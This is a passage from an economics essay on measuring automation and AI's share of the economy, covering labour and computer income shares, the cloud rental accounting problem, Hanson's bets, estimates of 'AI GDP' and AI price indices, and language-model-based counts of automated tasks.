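Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to isolate automation from these other influences in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They begin with the change in each industry's labour share. Some of that change happens because wages shift relative to the cost of machines, even when workers and machines keep the same tasks. They calculate this part using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 and attribute the rest to a change in the "task content" of production. A separate term covers shifts between industries, so the decline of a labour-intensive industry doesn't count as automation.

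Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 54% while wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is 0.8, the wage rise alone should have raised the labour share by (1 − 0.8) × 40% × 10%, or 0.8%, to about 60.5%. The actual share of 54% is about 11% lower than that, and the method attributes the difference to machines taking over tasks.

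New tasks for people have the opposite effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. To estimate the two effects separately, they assume that in any five-year window an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. They found that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year and reinstatement restored nearly all of it. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and reinstatement slowed to about 0.35%. On these figures, the net loss to workers from the two effects grew because automation sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed.

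The main objection is that "task content" is a residual, so it includes anything that lowers an industry's labour share and isn't in the other terms. If firms in the industry where workers earn $60 out of every $100 form a cartel and raise prices until value added reaches $111, the labour share falls to 54%, and the method shows the same loss of tasks to machines as before. The same error occurs if statisticians start counting software as an investment or if firms send labour-intensive work abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that the residual is more negative in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and more positive in those with more new job titles. This is fairly good evidence that automation is part of the residual, but it doesn't establish how large a part.

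The five-year rule also misses any automation that new tasks offset within the same five years. The result depends on how fast machines improve, too. If σ is 0.5 and better machines halve the cost of machine work relative to human work, the labour share in the example should have risen a good deal without displacement. The same fall from 60% to 54% would then imply roughly twice as much displacement. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that automation rose from a third of tasks to four fifths relies on large opposing forces of this kind, and a method that assumes slower improvement would miss them.

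### Computers' share of income

The share of income paid to computers is a narrower measure than the capital share because it excludes houses, oil wells and most other capital. Jones and Tonetti chart it for American private business using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It rose from about 3.7% of value added to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to about 3.0%. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of 50 million since the 1970s.

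They attribute this to the price of computing falling faster than firms found uses for more of it, as one would expect when σ is below 1. AI Frontiers makes the same argument using the example of a smartphone, which can do about 500 billion four-digit multiplications in the minute a person needs to do one. Multiplication is now practically free, so nobody earns much by doing it.

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than people can bring its owner more income than one that is far cheaper. Suppose firms need 1,000 invoices checked a day and people charge $2 for each. If a machine can do the work for $1.80, and firms check no more invoices than before, they pay its owner $1,800 a day. If a far better machine can do it for 2 cents, firms might check ten times as many invoices and still pay only $200, a ninth as much. AI Frontiers concludes that workers should hope for AI that is much better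 than they are, because AI that is only slightly better would take their jobs and also a large share of income.

How much can one infer about σ from the computer series? Suppose, for illustration, that computing capacity has grown a thousandfold relative to everything else in the economy since 2000. In the simple task model, several histories would take the share from 4.3% to 3.0%:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share of tasks that computers do |
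|---|---|
| 0.95 | no change |
| 0.5 | rises from 1% to 21% |
| 0.3 | rises from 1% to 53% |

So the same income series is compatible with computers taking over no new tasks or half the economy. The direction of Jones and Tonetti's inference is more reliable than any particular value. If σ were 1 or above, the share could have fallen only if people had taken tasks back from computers, which seems very unlikely.

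That inference still relies on the income data, which can be read in other ways. There was an investment boom in the late 1990s, so measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline. The share has fallen by 1.3 points from its peak, but by 0.7 points from its level before the boom.

Nobody directly observes what a firm's own computers earn, so statisticians estimate it from the value of the machines, the return that owners require and the rate at which the machines lose value through wear and falling prices. If the required return is 5%, wear is 20% a year and new servers get 15% cheaper each year, the owner of $1,000 worth of servers has to earn $400 a year from them to break even. If new servers get only 5% cheaper each year, the owner needs $300. The slower fall in prices therefore cuts the estimated income by a quarter for the same value of servers. Official computer prices did fall more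 slowly after the early 2000s, and economists disagree about how much of that slowdown was real.

Income may also have moved from hardware to software. The accounts list the two as separate assets, although neither earns income without the other. A company that spends less on servers and more on the programs that run on them may still have come to rely more on computers.

### Software capital and the cloud problem

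Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a combination of software, data and computing equipment. They propose two indicators of how far it has spread, the share of income it earns and the price of using it. They also distinguish industries that produce AI from those that use it. An AI company whose models write code for the next model is replacing labour with AI, but this doesn't mean that hospitals or shipping firms are doing so.

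In their American data for 1987 to 2024, the share of income going to software capital (including software and AI research) starts rising sharply in 2017. Much of the rise is in the software-producing industries, which make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy. Elsewhere the share going to digital capital has risen only modestly, with some growth from software research in manufacturing and in research services. The rise also began five years before ChatGPT, which is a reason for caution in crediting it to recent AI. Software may still have contributed a lot to growth. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2026), the same economists attribute half of recent growth in American labour productivity to software.

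An industry's accounts can leave out the AI it uses, because most firms rent AI instead of owning it. An insurer might have value added of $1,000, of which $600 goes to wages, $100 to the owners of its AI system and $300 to the owners of everything else. It could then sell the AI system to a cloud company and rent it back for $100. For simplicity, this example assumes that the cloud company has no staff or other costs.

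| | Insurer owns the AI | Insurer rents it for $100 | Insurer rents it for $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's value added | $1,000 | $900 | $850 |
| Insurer's labour share | 60% | 67% | 71% |
| Insurer's AI income share | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloud company's value added | none | $100 | $150 |
| AI income share of both firms together | 10% | 10% | 15% |

If an insurer rents its AI instead of owning it, the income from the AI no longer counts as the insurer's capital income, so the insurer's labour share rises even though it has not rehired anyone. The combined labour share of the insurer and the firm that owns the AI does not change, which is why Bontadini and colleagues think the problem mostly affects comparisons between industries.

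This no longer holds in the last column, where the cloud company has enough market power to charge $150. Measured income from AI is 50% higher, although the AI is no better. In the table, the insurer's other owners absorb the extra cost. If the insurer passes it on to customers, total value added rises to $1,050 and the labour share of the two firms together falls from 60% to 57%. If the cloud company is abroad, the fee is an import, and the insurer's country records no AI income.

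The 2025 accounting standard partly fixes this by treating some long leases of dedicated cloud hardware, and software licences of a year or more, as assets of the customer. It does not cover the usual way of buying AI, in which a firm pays for each request it sends to a model. Bontadini and colleagues therefore try adding cloud payments back to the capital income of the industries that pay them. This appreciably raises digital capital's share outside the software industry and narrows the gap between producers and users. The correction shows that official figures understate the use of digital capital, but not how much of the missing part is AI, because they couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing.

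They also estimate how easily firms switch between labour and various kinds of capital, using nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. The elasticity between labour and capital as a whole is 0.54. For several inputs, they use the Morishima elasticity. A value of 0.5 means that if one input becomes 1% more expensive and the firm adjusts everything it buys, its use of another input rises by 0.5% relative to the first. Their estimates range from 0.38 to 0.89. The elasticity of labour relative to information and communication technology (ICT), meaning hardware, software and communications equipment, is 0.59 when the price of ICT changes. If ICT gets 10% cheaper, spending on labour rises by about 4% relative to spending on ICT. Haskel (2026), one of the four economists, summarises the result in *Our AI work* by saying that past ICT was not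 a very good substitute for all types of labour taken together.

In a simulation where ICT prices fall by 10% a year, ICT's share of income reaches zero within thirty years and the labour share rises. The ICT share reaches exactly zero only because the equation subtracts a fixed amount from it for every 10% fall in price. No real economy would stop paying for computers. The direction is more credible, but it comes from data that end in 2019, before firms made much use of large language models, and that exclude the information and communication sector, which includes software. The economists also say that the cloud problem biases estimates like these downwards, so the true elasticities may be closer to 1 or even above it. They add that AI could change how firms combine tasks, as Amazon did in retail, and that past elasticities would then be a poor guide.

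These estimates are in some tension with the American data. With an elasticity below 1, software's share of income should fall as software gets cheaper, but the share has been rising since 2017. Firms may be giving software new tasks faster than its price falls. Software may replace people more easily inside the software industry, which the estimates exclude. Or software companies may be earning monopoly profits, which are hard to distinguish in the accounts from the return on their programs. Only the first two explanations would be a sign of progress in automation.

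### Hanson's bets

In late 2014, when many people expected software to start taking jobs much faster, Robin Hanson offered a bet about automation based on this kind of income share. He reasoned that if software could do many more jobs, firms would want more of it and need more computers to run it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the share of the American economy devoted to computer and electronics hardware had been falling, from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.7% in 2003 and 1.56% in 2012. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson gave odds of 20 to 1 that the share would not rise above 5% by 2025, a good bet for him if he thought the chance of such a rise was below about 5%. One person on Twitter took the bet for $50, and another offered the same bet at 30 to 1.

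Hanson made a second bet with the writer Chris Hallquist, staking $1,200 against $100 that the labour share would not fall below 40% by 2025. He noted that it had already dropped from 64% to 58% in a decade, which he thought was mainly for reasons other than automation, and that it might continue to fall. On 1 January 2025 he added that he had won but could not find Hallquist. The bureau's current indices imply a labour share of about 54.5% for 2024.

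The hardware share almost certainly stayed below 5% as well. Business investment in computers and software together peaks at around 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers, although that measures purchases and Hanson's figure seems to measure what American hardware makers produce. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, which would be only about 0.6% of American GDP even if American factories had made all of them.

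Hanson was betting on economic effects, and the outcome supports him because automation did not surge enough to show up in these figures. The outcome is much weaker evidence about AI's abilities. In 2014 no program could hold a conversation on almost any subject or write working code on request, and by the end of 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using programs that did both. The hardware share reflected almost none of this progress.

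Hanson's inference from higher demand to higher spending is weak, because firms can want far more computing and still spend the same fraction of their income on it if the price falls fast enough. He would have preferred to bet on demand for software, and on world figures instead of American ones, but found such statistics hard to find. The thresholds were also so far from the starting values that hardware's share could have doubled, or labour's fallen another 15 points, without changing who won. Hanson would have owed Hallquist $1,200 if the labour share had fallen to 39%, even if monopolies had caused the whole decline.

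## Estimates of the AI economy as a separate account

Hanson bet on computer hardware because good figures on software were hard to find, and a decade later there is no figure to look up for AI revenue either. The American national accounts have no separate line for AI, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) study *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Spending on AI is spread across cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and dozens of other categories. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tried to combine it in a single account. Their "AI GDP" is the most direct attempt so far to separate what AI produces from what people produce.

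### The AI island

If all the data centres and AI laboratories in the United States were on an island, and everything else, including every human worker, were on the mainland, the island's GDP would be the value of its final products minus its imports, as for any country.

The island's main export is inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. Its imports include electricity and the labour of the people who run the data centres and build services around the models. Training a new model counts as investment in "model capital", much as research and development already does in national accounts. Chips and buildings come from the mainland, so they count as both an investment and an import, and the two cancel out. They add to AI GDP only later, through the computing they do. When an AI company uses its own models to develop the next one, that work stays on the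 island and doesn't count as an export.

Measuring AI GDP solves the problem of the insurer that sold its AI system and rented it back, because AI GDP includes the system's earnings regardless of who owns the chips.

AI GDP measures what people pay for AI, or would pay at market rates, rather than the benefit they get from it. If a lawyer pays $200 a month for a model that saves her twenty hours, the AI economy's exports are $200, and any benefit beyond that belongs to the rest of the economy. AI GDP is therefore a broad version of the AI income share.

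### From electricity to dollars

Few companies publish what their AI computing is worth, so Korinek and McKelvey start from a projection of how much electricity American AI data centres use. They divide this by the power each type of chip draws to get the hours the chips run, then multiply the hours by the price of renting such a chip.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year can run about 71,000 chips for 8,760 hours each, if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing is worth $1.25 billion, while the electricity costs $70 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

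For the United States as a whole, the method gives $37 billion of computing in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew faster than its value because newer chips do more work for the same rent. Spending on computing equivalent to one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, fell from about $34,000 to about $20,500. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. It shows spending growing by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% in the American estimate. They think the two estimates agree well enough, given the difference in coverage.

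The estimate converts computing to AI GDP by assuming that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference, and that companies sell inference for 1.5 times what the computing is worth. It then subtracts imports.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
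| Labour | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| **AI GDP** | **41.9** | **102.5** | **250.7** |
| Share of American GDP | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.8% |

The last row uses BEA's GDP in current dollars, which was roughly $28 trillion, $29 trillion and $31 trillion in the three years. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to all three figures, but even a 2% change in GDP would move the 2025 share by less than 0.02 percentage points. AI GDP in 2025 was about as large as the revenue of U.S. passenger airlines.

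### How firm the total is

The equal split between training and inference is based on anecdotes, but changing it has little effect on the estimate. AI GDP in 2025 would be $229 billion if inference took a quarter of the computing and $273 billion if it took three quarters. The markup matters more, with AI GDP ranging from $196 billion with no markup to $306 billion if companies charged double the value of the computing. AI's share of GDP therefore stays between about 0.6% and 1% under fairly large changes to either assumption. But an error in the electricity projection or the rental prices would directly change the total, and Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent for each type of chip constant over time.

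Training is a bigger problem for using AI GDP to measure progress, because it makes up 44% of the 2025 figure and the account values it at cost. If a laboratory uses $1 billion of computing to train a model and then discards the model, AI GDP still rises by nearly $1 billion. Without training, AI GDP would be under half a percent of American GDP.

Like ordinary GDP, the figure also ignores depreciation. Subtracting the cost of replacing the island's chips would make it smaller, perhaps by a lot.

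### Why real AI GDP has no meaningful share

A dollar bought far more AI in 2025 than in 2023. Korinek and McKelvey correct for this with a quality adjustment and find that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and again in 2025, or 744-fold over the two years. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 was $31.2 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2023. The same index puts AI GDP in 2023 at $0.34 billion in 2025 prices.

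| Prices used | AI GDP in 2023 | Share of GDP | AI GDP in 2025 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own | $41.9 billion | 0.15% | $250.7 billion | 0.8% |
| 2023 | $41.9 billion | 0.15% | $31,213 billion | over 100% |
| 2025 | $0.34 billion | about 0.001% | $250.7 billion | 0.8% |

A share of over 100% is impossible, but correct arithmetic can produce one when new quantities are valued at old prices. Suppose the people of a small town buy 10 pages of machine translation at $1 a page and spend $990 on everything else. A year later a page costs 1 cent, they buy 2,000 pages for $20, and nothing else has changed. Translation has gone from 1% of their spending to 2%. At the old price, the 2,000 pages would be worth $2,000, or two thirds of everything the town buys. But people buy that many only because pages are now nearly free. At the old price, 2,000 pages would have taken twice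 the town's entire budget.

Prices make translation and haircuts comparable because they show how much of one people will give up for a little more of the other. The old price dates from when translation was scarce in the town. Using it to value 2,000 pages assumes that the last page is worth as much as the first.

The town's measured growth also depends on which prices are used. Its output rises by 199% at the old prices and by 2% at the new ones. Statisticians usually take the geometric mean of the two results, called a Fisher index, which here gives growth of 75%. They also recalculate the weights every year and chain the results together, to avoid comparing distant years at a single set of prices. Korinek and McKelvey follow this standard method, which is a sensible way to measure growth. But chained volumes for the parts of an economy don't add up to the volume of the whole, and the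 mismatch gets worse the further relative prices move. Dividing a part's chained volume by the whole's therefore doesn't give its share of output. The share has to be calculated at each year's own prices, which gives 0.15% and 0.8%.

Korinek and McKelvey present the real figures as a measure of AI's productive capacity, not as a claim that AI outproduced the American economy. They estimate that if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and it also depends on the averaging. For 2024, the same calculation gives nearly 4 points at 2023 prices and about a third of a point at 2024 prices.

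They also think the nominal share could start to catch up. Today a new model competes mainly with last year's models, so prices collapse. Once AI can do whole jobs, buyers may compare its price with a wage, and the price could fall more slowly. That seems to require computing to stay scarce, because if it is plentiful, competition between AI companies should push prices towards cost, however much a human worker would charge.

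### How fast the price of AI falls

Korinek and McKelvey's price index for inference falls about 94% a year, while an index by Bontadini and colleagues falls 38.5%. Over two years, a price of $100 would fall to about 40 cents by the first index and to $38 by the second.

The faster index uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers send requests to many companies' models. It groups models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracks the price of the cheapest model in each tier each month. A new top tier enters a month after its launch, so the arrival of an expensive model isn't counted as a price rise. The price per token (a fragment of a word) falls about 97% a year, but the number of tokens per answer grows about 2.2 times a year, so the price of an answer falls somewhat less.

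Bontadini and colleagues instead look at the launch prices of 21 leading models, released between March 2023 and March 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Those prices fell 24.5% a year. Dividing each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a faster decline of 38.5% a year. The 95% confidence interval for that second figure is wide, from 14% to 56%, because the sample is small.

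Most of the difference comes from what each index holds fixed. Korinek and McKelvey track the price of a given level of performance, while Bontadini and colleagues track something closer to the price of the newest models. Similarly, someone who always buys the newest laptop spends about the same every few years, while someone content with a ten-year-old model's performance can get it for very little. DeepSeek's R1 launched in January 2025 at $1.37 per million tokens, compared with $45 for GPT-4 at its launch. An index of the cheapest models consists of price cuts like this, but Bontadini and colleagues exclude R1 because they regard its price as a one-off shock from a new competitor.

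The slower index's correction for capability is rather arbitrary because the capability score has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's score would shrink the correction without changing the gaps between models. The correction also looks too large for the scale that Bontadini and colleagues describe. They report that the price of a leading model fell from $45 to $21 per million tokens, or to about $8 after the correction. A correction that large would require scores to have risen 2.6-fold since GPT-4, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 the following year.

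Estimates of real output depend heavily on the choice of index. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the value of AI services rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025. This corresponds to a 1,500-fold increase in real output under their index and a 16-fold increase under the other index.

Which index is closer to the truth depends on the work. A company that uses AI to check invoices wants the cheapest model that makes few enough mistakes, so the faster index describes its costs well. A laboratory that wants help with an unsolved problem will keep paying for the best model. No index based on benchmark scores can measure what the improvement is worth to either of them. The economist Timothy Taylor objects in his blog Conversable Economist (2026) that more speed and power may be worth a great deal up to some point and much less beyond it. For example, someone who wants a thank-you letter edited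 gains nothing from a model's ability to prove theorems.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the quality gains. This is true of the amount of computing, which more than tripled each year without any adjustment for better models. It is less clear for the growth attributed to better models, because the two indices are so far apart. Official statisticians are much more cautious, and usually regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year as outliers.

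### Revenue

A simpler approach is to add up what AI companies sell. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, tools and cloud services at $72 billion in 2025. Even if American companies had earned all of it, this would be about 0.2% of American GDP. Another $110 billion came from higher prices for older software with AI features added, and $24 billion from AI agents inside such software, for a total of $206 billion, or 0.7%. These figures combine company reports with industry estimates and are not audited. The $110 billion is especially hard to interpret because firms pay the higher subscription prices whether or not their staff use the AI features.

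Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $164 billion for AI services in the United States alone is more than twice the worldwide figure of $72 billion. Part of the gap arises because their method deliberately counts free chatbots, which use as much electricity as paid ones but bring in no sales. Some of it may be error in the electricity projection or the markup.

Adding the revenues of AI companies to those of the cloud companies that supply them counts the same computing twice, because revenue, unlike value added, includes the cost of inputs bought from other companies. Bontadini and colleagues try to remove this double counting, which press reports of company revenues usually leave in.

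AI sales grew quickly in 2026. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output (sales before subtracting purchased goods and services). Among several hundred customers of the expense-management company Emburse, quarterly spending on AI doubled from $28.1 million at the start of 2026 to $56.2 million in the third quarter, according to Investimenti Magazine's *AI, investimenti e importazioni*. Ten customers accounted for 58% of the third-quarter total, so it is a poor guide to the average firm's spending, but the median customer's spending also nearly tripled, to about $6,200.

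Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, and that software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features.

### Investment

Investment in AI is several times larger than its revenue. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projects AI-related spending of $840 billion in the United States in 2026, between 2% and 3% of GDP, and $220 billion in China. *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the team expects rising investment by the big American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth, and AI-related capital spending in China to add less than 0.4 points to growth there.

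Most of this is spending on AI, not output produced by AI. Electricians, builders and chip factories produce a data centre, and AI produces nothing there until the data centre is running. Companies invest because of what they expect AI to earn, so if they lost confidence, investment would collapse even if the models worked as well as before.

Investment contributes to growth only while it is rising. In an economy of $31 trillion, an increase from $500 billion to $840 billion adds 1.1 percentage points to growth. If investment then stays at $840 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year, even though companies keep installing chips at the same rate.

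Imports complicate the figures further. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a data centre in the United States, including $7 million on servers from Taiwan. Statisticians add $10 million of investment to GDP and subtract $7 million of imports, leaving the $3 million produced by people and machines in the United States. Estimates that skip the subtraction make AI's contribution to growth look much larger. ColoradoBiz describes a dispute, centred on the treatment of imports, in which some economists credited AI spending with half or more of American growth in 2025 and others credited it with very little.

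Importing AI equipment does not in itself lower GDP, because subtracting imports only removes equipment already counted as investment. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* mistakenly concludes that AI is holding growth back, citing an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off that rate. In Investimenti Magazine's breakdown of the same quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The breakdown doesn't show the construction of data centres and power stations separately, and more of that work is domestic.

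### What statistical agencies plan

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, does not include a measure like AI GDP. While preparing it, statisticians considered a proposal from the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. According to the UN Statistics Division's summary of the consultation that followed, respondents generally agreed that AI belongs among intellectual property products, alongside software and databases. They agreed less about whether countries should report it separately within that category, because AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary software. Several also wanted more guidance on how to measure the volume of AI and how fast it depreciates.

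The revised standard counts data as an asset, which may affect machines' measured share more. A BEA study, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, applied this rule to American accounts for 2002 to 2024 and found that it raised the contribution of information technology capital to growth by about a third.

BEA is also preparing an estimate of the AI economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how its staff could build a satellite account, which regroups the ordinary figures around a theme without changing GDP. The method is to identify the relevant products, estimate how much of each belongs to the theme, and calculate the value added and employment attributable to that share. An earlier satellite account put the digital economy at 10% of GDP in 2022.

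The middle step is the difficult one for AI because the underlying tables have no product category that contains only AI, even though they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gap with chip makers' financial reports, commercial data or counts of workers in AI-related occupations. New official surveys would take many years. Price indices would be harder still, and Bontadini and colleagues point out that an official index built on capability scores would depend on a private organisation's benchmarks. In the meantime, Brookings proposes an index of how intensively each sector and region uses generative AI, based on surveys and usage data from the companies that supply the technology.

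BEA's director announced in June that the agency would publish experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). In mid-November BEA still listed the figures as planned, now under the name "super intelligence", because an executive order required federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

Arora's description of AI production includes building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy. Korinek and McKelvey's island imports its data centres and electricity, so neither counts towards AI GDP. BEA's total could therefore be several times their estimate of 0.8% of GDP without contradicting it, since it would include the wages of the construction workers who build the data centres.

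## Counts of tasks that machines have taken over

Income shares and AI GDP depend on prices, so they can stay small while machines take over a great deal of work. Counting the tasks that machines do would avoid this problem. No statistical agency keeps such a count, so economists rely on the judgement of language models, employers, or workers and experts who rate occupations. Machines do about four fifths of the work by one estimate and about a fifth by another, largely because the two estimates start from different lists of tasks.

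### A language model's history of automation

Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each sector, such as attaching tyres or installing windscreens in a car plant. Each task had to be one that people could do, at least in principle, and that the industry carried out both in 1950 and today. They then asked the tool what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals. The share of tasks automated, β, is the unweighted average of these fractions.

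Less than half of farm tasks were automatic in 1950 by this count. In recent years the share has been around 50% in retail and over 85% in computers and electronics. For private business as a whole, the paper gives β and the capital share at four dates:

| Year | Share of tasks automated (β) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

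Between 1950 and 2000, machines took over more than half of the tasks that people still did, but the capital share fell by two percentage points. After 2000, the capital share rose by nine percentage points even though automation slowed slightly. If these values of β are roughly right, using the capital share to measure automation would have been misleading in both periods.

A chart of β can also mislead, because it flattens even when automation continues at the same pace. Jones and Tonetti define the automation rate as the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year, and it has averaged 1.7% since 1950. Automation added 1.1 percentage points a year to β in 1950 and adds 0.3 today, because fewer human tasks remain.

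The labels may be unreliable. The instructions define automated tasks as ones "performed without human involvement". Read literally, that excludes a tractor with a driver. Unattended machines probably did not do a third of the work of American business in 1950, so the model presumably counted many machines with operators. That may be sensible, but if the model applied a looser standard to some decades than to others, the trend is wrong. The model was also instructed not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, which could push the share up. And the instructions for car making refer to "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture.

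### The freeze experiment

Automating a task adds nothing to growth at the moment when a firm switches from a person to a machine. Suppose a clerk checks invoices for $2 each, while the cost of checking them with software falls gradually from $3. The firm switches when the software also costs $2, so it saves nothing that day. Ten years later the software costs 50 cents and the firm saves $1.50 an invoice, but in growth accounting, that saving counts as the result of better software. Jones and Tonetti prove that the same holds for a whole economy when costs change smoothly.

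Still, the firm benefits from the better software only because it switched. To measure that benefit, they work out what would have happened if firms had stopped switching in 1950. In this scenario, machines and people keep improving at the tasks each already did, as fast as they actually improved, but no more tasks move from people to machines.

The quantity they track is total factor productivity, which is output growth beyond what additional workers and capital account for. It grew by 1.2% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. They split it like this:

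productivity growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with everything else, such as improvements in product quality. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improved at their tasks than people did at theirs.

The baseline estimate uses the language model's labels. A measure of labour productivity, adjusted for changes in the labour share, grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from automation letting the workforce concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, that is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1, so machines must account for all the growth, which gives their minimum lead of 3.6 points a year.

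In the frozen economy, the capital share shrinks almost to zero, so the second term of the sum does too. At least 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual growth disappears, or 87% when calculated from unrounded figures.

When Jones and Tonetti instead freeze the list of automated tasks in 1987, they find that at least 57% of productivity growth is lost in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers. These figures are lower partly because the loss builds up over time, and a later start leaves less time for that. In farming, the loss since 1950 is at least 28%. Farming's capital share was already high and took longer to fall.

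### How much depends on the labels

The 87% figure depends a lot on σ. The loss is at least 57% at σ = 0.1 and at least 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The σ = 0.5 case also requires people and everything else to have been getting worse by at least 0.9% a year, which is hard to believe.

Halving the measured automation rate weakens the result more, because it cuts the machines' minimum lead to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti don't report the lost share of growth for this case, but on their rounded figures the guaranteed minimum loss would be at most about 3%. The true loss could be larger, since the method gives only a minimum, but there would no longer be evidence for a large one.

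An error of that size is plausible. Half the measured rate would bring β from a third in 1950 to 64% in 2023, instead of 81%. So the finding that automation accounted for most growth holds only if a language model's estimate is off by much less than 17 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to get standard errors. Repetition will reveal random mistakes but not ones the model makes every time, perhaps because histories of industry cover machines that worked more than jobs that stayed manual. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) offers some evidence that such labels are stable. It used a language model to score 19,000 tasks, and the results held under a different prompt. But those scores measure what AI could do now, and a model's labels for 1957 could be consistent and still wrong.

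Results have also changed between versions of the paper. In February 2026, the summary of a talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed "around half" of past growth to automation. An earlier abstract by Jones and Tonetti gave the machines' lead as at least 5 points a year, using a slightly different definition. The March draft gives it as at least 3 points a year across all sectors.

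Two assumptions would matter even if the labels were perfect. The first is that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. This is less convincing for lift operators, whose work was easy for both people and machines. The second is that machines would have improved just as fast in the frozen economy. As the paper acknowledges, inventors would presumably have put less effort into machines that nobody could use for anything new. In that case, growth would have suffered even more.

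### Ratings by workers and experts

The O*NET database of occupations also includes a rating of automation. Workers in each occupation, or experts on it, answer the question "How automated is your current job?" by choosing one of five answers from "not at all" to "completely". SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, reproduces the question in this wording.

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 of these reports, covering 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019, to test the claim that a wave of automation was about to transform work. Robin Hanson had bet against that claim in 2014. Scholl and Hanson reasoned that if new technology had started such a wave, the average rating should have risen, or different kinds of job should have become automated.

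They found neither. A job's pay, its number of workers and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in automation ratings between jobs. Twenty-five ordinary job features from O*NET explained about 55%, and the other predictors added little to these. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the job. Repeating the same tasks and working indoors in a controlled environment also predicted automation, while jobs that need creative thinking tended to have low ratings. The features that predicted automation in 1999 still did so in 2019, so the kind of automation appears not to have changed.

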